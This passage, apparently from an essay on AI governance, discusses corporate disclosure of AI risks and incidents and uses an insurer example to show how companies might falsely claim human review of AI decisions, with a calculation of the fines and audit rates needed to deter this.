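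Cybersecurity shows how disclosure can become routine. Research that Allmendinger and colleagues review found that companies' warnings about cyber risk were associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include the warnings whether or not they were especially exposed. Strauss and colleagues nevertheless cite the 2011 guidance as a model for AI. Their evidence is better for the 2023 rule on incidents, after which they say companies reported breaches faster and in more comparable form, and appeared to devote more resources to the problem. Counts of decisions and test results are like breach reports in that a company can't copy them from a competitor, as it can a paragraph about possible risks.

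Several changes that followed AI incidents had little to do with filings. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. They want public authorities to make harm expensive for the company that causes it. One example they give is Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which can fine online services up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

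Honest reporting may not last without such pressure, because competition rewards firms that evade costly limits on AI, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. Suppose two insurers each handle 39,000 claims a year with AI recommendations. At the first, staff review each claim for 30 minutes, which takes about 12.5 full-time employees. At the second, staff click through each claim in a minute, which takes less than half of one employee's time. At €60,000 per employee, the second insurer saves about €725,000 a year, and both can report that people decide every claim.

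If a regulator has a one-in-ten chance of discovering this in any year, the fine would have to exceed €7.25 million to make the false report unprofitable on average. If more frequent audits raised the chance to one in two, €1.45 million would be enough. Governments also have a reason to be lax, because insurers may move their claims departments from a country that audits strictly to a neighbour that accepts a ticked box without an audit. A government can prevent this by applying the duty to every insurer that sells policies in its market, wherever the claims are decided.
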